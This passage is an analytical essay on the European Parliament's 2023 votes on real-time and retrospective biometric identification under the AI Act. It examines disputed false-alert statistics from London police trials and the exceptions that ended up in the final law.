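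Schwab was right that the EPP had never hidden its disagreement, but tabling new amendments to an agreed text a month later is different from asking for a separate vote on it. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*, which also printed Lenaers's defence of the amendments, reports that an agreement prohibiting new ones broke down. Rocking Robots, a technology news site, describes a narrower promise that the EPP would not table "key" votes that might threaten its support for the entire law. If that version is right, the EPP has some defence, because most of its members backed the law even after losing. The EPP probably broke the deal as its partners understood it. That gave them good reason to be angry, but it doesn't affect whether the police should have the exceptions.

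### The plenary vote of 14 June 2023

The plenary upheld the ban on live RBI by 335 votes to 235. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso say members rejected the EPP's amendment, while Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, says they voted to keep the committees' ban. The list in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) supports Homo Digitalis's account, because the entry for the clause on live RBI gives the numbers of committee amendments. The political meaning is much the same, since members who wanted exceptions had to vote against a ban that had none.

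MEPs also rejected, by 327 to 233, a recital (a paragraph in the preamble explaining the law's purpose) in which the EPP argued that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits of live RBI, above all for children's safety, could outweigh the risks. All the EPP's other amendments along these lines failed too, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

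That last result is a poor measure of members' views on face recognition, because most of the EPP voted for a law whose ban it had just tried to weaken. The vote on the ban itself is a better measure. Its majority of 100 was smaller than the 144 of October 2021, when the question was vaguer, and the result would have been a tie if 50 members had changed sides. EDRi, which puts the majorities in the biometric votes at between 38 and 94, described the outcome as neither very close nor a landslide. Its upper figure matches the majority in the vote on the recital, so EDRi apparently left out the vote on the ban or used a different count.

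Neither these totals nor her group's position establishes how Delbos-Corfield voted. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) exaggerated when it announced that MEPs had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance" in public spaces.

### Where the Parliament stopped short

| Practice | The Parliament's position | What remained legal |
|---|---|---|
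| Live RBI | Ban in publicly accessible spaces | No police exception |
| Post RBI | Ban with an exception for the police | Court-approved searches after listed serious crimes |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Use elsewhere, under the high-risk rules |
| Predictive policing | Ban on systems based on profiling, location or past offences | Little that critics had objected to |
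| Behavioural surveillance | No general ban | Software that looks for unusual behaviour |

The Parliament backed the full ban on live RBI that its supporters wanted. It extended the prohibition beyond law enforcement to include the shops and football clubs that the Commission had left out.

The police could still use post RBI if a judge approved a targeted search in advance and the search concerned a serious crime that had already taken place. EDRi was disappointed because it considers retrospective identification just as harmful as live identification.

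The exception was nevertheless narrow. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas list the crimes it covered, which include terrorism, human trafficking, corruption, computer crime, counterfeiting of means of payment and organised crime. Murder, robbery and kidnapping are not on the list, so police could have searched footage for a card counterfeiter but not for a murderer who acted alone. Benifei assured the plenary that "when the worst happens, we can act", but the text did not allow this for many of the worst crimes. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas complain mainly that waiting for a judge could let a perpetrator escape. The choice of crimes seems the more serious flaw, because an urgent procedure could solve the delay but would not add the missing crimes.

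The Parliament left emotion recognition legal outside the four listed settings. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, notes that it classified the remaining uses as high-risk, so a shop could have analysed its customers' faces if the system met the requirements. EDRi, which believes the software is intrusive and rests on pseudo-science, found this incoherent, since such software would be no more reliable in a shop. The distinction makes more sense as a judgement about power, because a police officer, employer or teacher can do much more harm with a wrong reading than a shopkeeper can.

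The campaigners' clearest defeat was on behavioural surveillance, the subject of the letter Delbos-Corfield had signed in March. An amendment to ban it failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). Her signature makes it likely that she supported the amendment, but it does not show how she voted. Parliament thus declined to put into law a ban it had called for in a non-binding resolution in October 2021.

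Negotiations with the governments began that same evening. The Commission still wanted exceptions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that Margrethe Vestager called after the vote for strict guardrails on face recognition, with room for cases such as terrorism and missing children. Several governments had already said they would not accept a ban, and the final law of 2024 again let the police use live biometric identification in some cases.

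## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

The EPP and the supporters of a full ban disagreed about facts as well as values. They disputed how often face recognition picks out the wrong person, how much it helps the police, and whether exceptions stay as narrow as lawmakers write them. Most of the evidence comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live face recognition in 2016. The AI Act does not bind the Met, so the Met's record is better evidence of what the technology can do than of how police would behave under EU rules.

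### Where the 81% figure came from

Delbos-Corfield sponsored a study in 2022. According to its executive summary, published by Greens/EFA, the Met's system was "verifiably accurate in just 19% of cases" and 81% of the people it flagged were innocent.

Both numbers come from Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019), a study of the Met's early trials. They observed six of the ten trials, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat with the officers in the control room and recorded what happened after each alert. The watchlists contained between 306 and 2,401 people.

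The six trials produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom got away, usually by disappearing into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verifiably correct. The other 81% were 14 confirmed errors and 20 alerts that nobody checked, and Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote against reading the result as only eight correct matches. Davies (2019) nevertheless reported the claim that 81% of flagged suspects were innocent, and the Greens/EFA study repeated it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) dropped the word "verifiably" and called the system accurate about 19% of the time.

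The real share of false alerts was probably not much lower than 81%. If the officers were right about all 16 alerts they dismissed, 30 of the 42 alerts were false, or 71%. If the alerts for the four people who got away were also false, the share was 81%. The campaigners were wrong to present this upper limit as a measurement. The figure also came from a very small sample, and the software was old by the time Parliament voted in 2023.

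A more lasting result is that officers found 26 alerts credible enough to act on, but only eight turned out to be right. Defenders of police exceptions rely on a human check before anyone is stopped, but in these trials that check apparently let through about half of the false alerts.

### The London figures of 2025 and 2026

The Met's recent numbers are far better. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a separate police trial on London's railways produced one false match among more than 500,000 faces.

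The 0.0003% and 81% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all faces and the second is a share of alerts. An example shows how much the second falls when the first does. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects nine of those ten.

| Chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
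|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.0003% (the Met's figure) | about 0.3 | 9 | 3% |

The two kinds of error rate differ greatly at 0.1%, but both are low at the Met's rate. The Met's totals are consistent with this, since it made 962 arrests in the same year that it counted ten false alerts.

The false-alert rate doesn't count wanted people the cameras missed, and the 90% in the example is an assumption. The Met sets a high threshold for alerts, typically 0.64, which makes misses more likely. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate and balanced between ethnic groups and sexes at thresholds of 0.6 and above.

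BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, but even if 40% of the people walking past had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about 1% of the time. The software could produce this result without being less accurate for black people in general. Face recognition tends to confuse people who look alike, so a watchlist with many black faces will cause more false alerts among black passers-by.

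The choice of places could matter too. Research by Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, found that over half of the deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the London average, according to the London Assembly (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because choosing areas at random might also put a large share of deployments in such areas.

### Which arguments survive better accuracy

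Delbos-Corfield's first argument in 2021 was that these technologies magnify discrimination, and she supported it with a study of software errors. That evidence is now much weaker. There is also less reason for de Marco's worry that people will have to prove that a match is wrong, at least for live searches in London, where the false alerts of 2024–25 led to short conversations and no arrests. The concern about who is on the watchlist remains. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest, which applies even if the software recognised every one of them correctly.

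Self-censorship does not depend on error rates either. The final AI Act partly accepts this argument. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, one of the Act's recitals acknowledges that live identification makes people feel constantly watched and may deter them from exercising freedoms such as assembly. The London trials also showed how hard it is to opt out. Fussey and Murray point out that a researcher would treat avoiding the cameras as refusing to take part in a trial, while a police officer may see it as a reason for suspicion. EDRi reports that officers stopped people who avoided the cameras or covered their faces, and that some were fined.

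The Met answers that about 80% of Londoners support its use of the technology. An earlier survey by London's police ethics panel, cited by Fussey and Murray, found 57% in favour overall but only 45% among 16- to 24-year-olds. Neither poll measures self-censorship, since someone can approve of the cameras and still stay away from a demonstration because of them.

Even a perfectly accurate system would not meet De Marco's demand for a link between a person's conduct and the collection of that person's data. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about three arrests for every 10,000 faces. A perfect system would still have to scan the other 9,997. The Met replies that it deletes those people's biometric data immediately, and a court has since held that its policy complies with human rights law. Because the European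 Convention on Human Rights binds Britain too, this ruling is evidence against the claim that the Convention forbids live face recognition outright, although the European Court of Human Rights could disagree.

### What the police gained

De Marco wrote that biometric identification brings no security. The London arrests make that claim very hard to defend. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 had been wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman. Ordinary policing had not found him in nearly ten years, so the cameras are very probably the reason he was caught.

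Most of the other arrests are harder to judge. The Met says that these people might otherwise have remained at large, but some would have been caught at home or during a traffic stop. To find out how much difference the cameras made, researchers would have to compare similar areas with and without them, or compare the cameras' results with what the same officers achieve in the same hours using other methods. Fussey and Murray had already criticised the early trials because the Met concentrated on technical performance and had no clear plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police.

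Two later projects, with about the same number of faces, show how much the results vary:

- In Croydon, in south London, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports more than 470,000 passers-by and 173 arrests.
- The railway trial scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, but Liang reports no arrests that came directly from face recognition.

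The railway system made only one false match, so false matches cannot explain its failure. More likely, few people on its watchlist walked past, or it missed those who did. Low error rates therefore do not show that a search is necessary. The police need a reason to expect the wanted person in that place, and a judge applying the European test of necessity ought to ask for one.

The London successes are also a poor guide to what the EPP's exceptions would achieve. In July 2025 the cameras in Lewisham picked out a convicted stalker, and officers found that he was using a private browser in breach of a court order. He went to prison for 20 months. But he was on the watchlist so that police could check whether he was obeying the order, and none of the exceptions discussed in Brussels would have allowed that search. The record consists mostly of arrests of wanted adults, and neither of the Met's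 two announcements mentions a missing child found or a terrorist attack prevented, although the force would have had every reason to advertise such a case. The argument from kidnapped children may still be right, because such cases are rare and one success would matter a great deal, but it rests on what the technology could do in an emergency.

### The French Olympics trial

Delbos-Corfield had asked the National Assembly in a letter to stop the French experiment, but it went ahead. The trial tested event detection, not identification, so its results don't show whether face recognition works. They are relevant to the complaint in the letter that nobody had shown such systems to be useful.

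The official evaluation reached the interior ministry in early 2025. The evaluators found that the software's performance varied widely with the kind of event, the operator and the camera position. It was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but much less reliable with abandoned objects. In a May 2025 question to the government, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, Bernalicis describes the results as mixed, with limited effects on security and serious risks to privacy. He is a left-wing opponent of the technology, but the technical findings support the word "mixed".

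The government wanted to continue anyway, and before the evaluation could be properly debated, it used an amendment to a transport-security bill to extend the trial until 2027. The Constitutional Council struck the extension down on 24 April 2025. Its objection was procedural, because the amendment had too little to do with the original bill, although Bernalicis presents the decision as a defence of fundamental principles. The government was free to try again, and a later bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics contained another extension to the end of 2027. The signatories of the 2023 letter had correctly predicted that a temporary experiment would be hard to end, but the trial did not move from detecting events to identifying faces, which was their more serious fear.

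### The conditions in the final AI Act

The final law lets the police use live RBI for three purposes that resemble those in the Commission's 2021 draft. They can use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of serious crimes. The last exception is narrower than in the draft. The list of offences has been cut from 32 categories to 16, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years instead of three.

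Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must limit the search in time and place, assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, they may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Police may do this only if their country has passed a law permitting it, and a country may also adopt stricter rules or keep the complete ban.

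Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* points to a weakness in the exception for suspects. In 2021 alone, courts used European arrest warrants to seek more than 6,000 people suspected of such offences. A police force with a long enough list could always claim to be looking for someone. The requirement to justify the place and time should prevent this, since few of the 6,000 are likely to be in any particular station, but only if the judge insists on it.

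The rules for post RBI are much lighter. Police may search recordings for a suspect or convicted offender if they request approval within 48 hours, and an administrative authority can give it. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to an offence, such as a picture of the robber in a shop. The search must be targeted, but the crime need not be serious. Parliament's text of June 2023 had required a judge's prior approval and a crime from a short list. Greens/EFA regrets the loss of the restriction to listed crimes, which is important because, as Ragazzi warns, recordings can reveal more than a live camera.

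Parliament also lost most of its other restrictions on the police. The ban on emotion recognition now covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Predictive policing is illegal only when software assesses a person based solely on a profile or personality traits, and forecasts about places remain legal. The Act does not apply to national security. Bernalicis cites the investigative outlet Disclose, which reported that a French representative told other governments in November 2022 that this exclusion must be kept "at all costs".

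### Have the exceptions stayed narrow?

The ban on live RBI has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines, which Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, summarises. One forbidden use is police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. The guidelines, which are not binding, confirm that the ban covers only the use of live systems, so companies may still sell them. The rules for post RBI belong to the chapter on high-risk systems, which was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that chapter, until December 2027 at the latest for biometrics.

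Opponents of exceptions expect them to grow. A United Nations report on counter-terrorism supports this view, finding that the promised limits on exceptional technologies "rarely hold". But the report covers the whole world, including many countries whose courts offer little resistance. The evidence from London is more detailed. During the early trials there, Fussey and Murray heard planners argue several times for much larger watchlists because these would produce more matches. The cameras also flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for minor offences that would probably not have put them on a watchlist. By 2026 the Met was expanding from Croydon to the West End and Soho without a specific law to restrain it, which is why Big Brother Watch wanted it to wait for Parliament. London's experience therefore shows that police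 will use the freedom they have, but it cannot show whether they would exceed limits like those in the AI Act.

The use of live RBI has spread slowly in the EU. In early 2024, Greens/EFA wrote that no national law allowed it. EDRi saw strong support for complete national bans in Austria and Germany. But the German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024. In July 2025, police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition near the main station, with a judge's approval, to look for missing people, trafficking victims and terrorist threats. These purposes are close to the two exceptions Schwab had defended in Parliament, and the deployment is a fair example of the narrow use the EPP had in mind.

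Hungary is the country Delbos-Corfield had warned about. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break Hungary's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. More than 100,000 people still joined the Budapest Pride march in June, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. The turnout suggests that the threat of face recognition does not always prevent large protests, although nobody can count the people who stayed at home because of it.

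The AI Act's exceptions cannot be read to allow a live search for these marchers, because attending a banned march is not one of the 16 listed offences and does not carry a four-year sentence. Hungary therefore did not need a generous exception in the Act to pass its law. A complete ban on live RBI would not have stopped police from identifying marchers later from recordings, but Parliament's stricter conditions for post RBI would have forbidden this, since they allowed such searches only after listed serious crimes.
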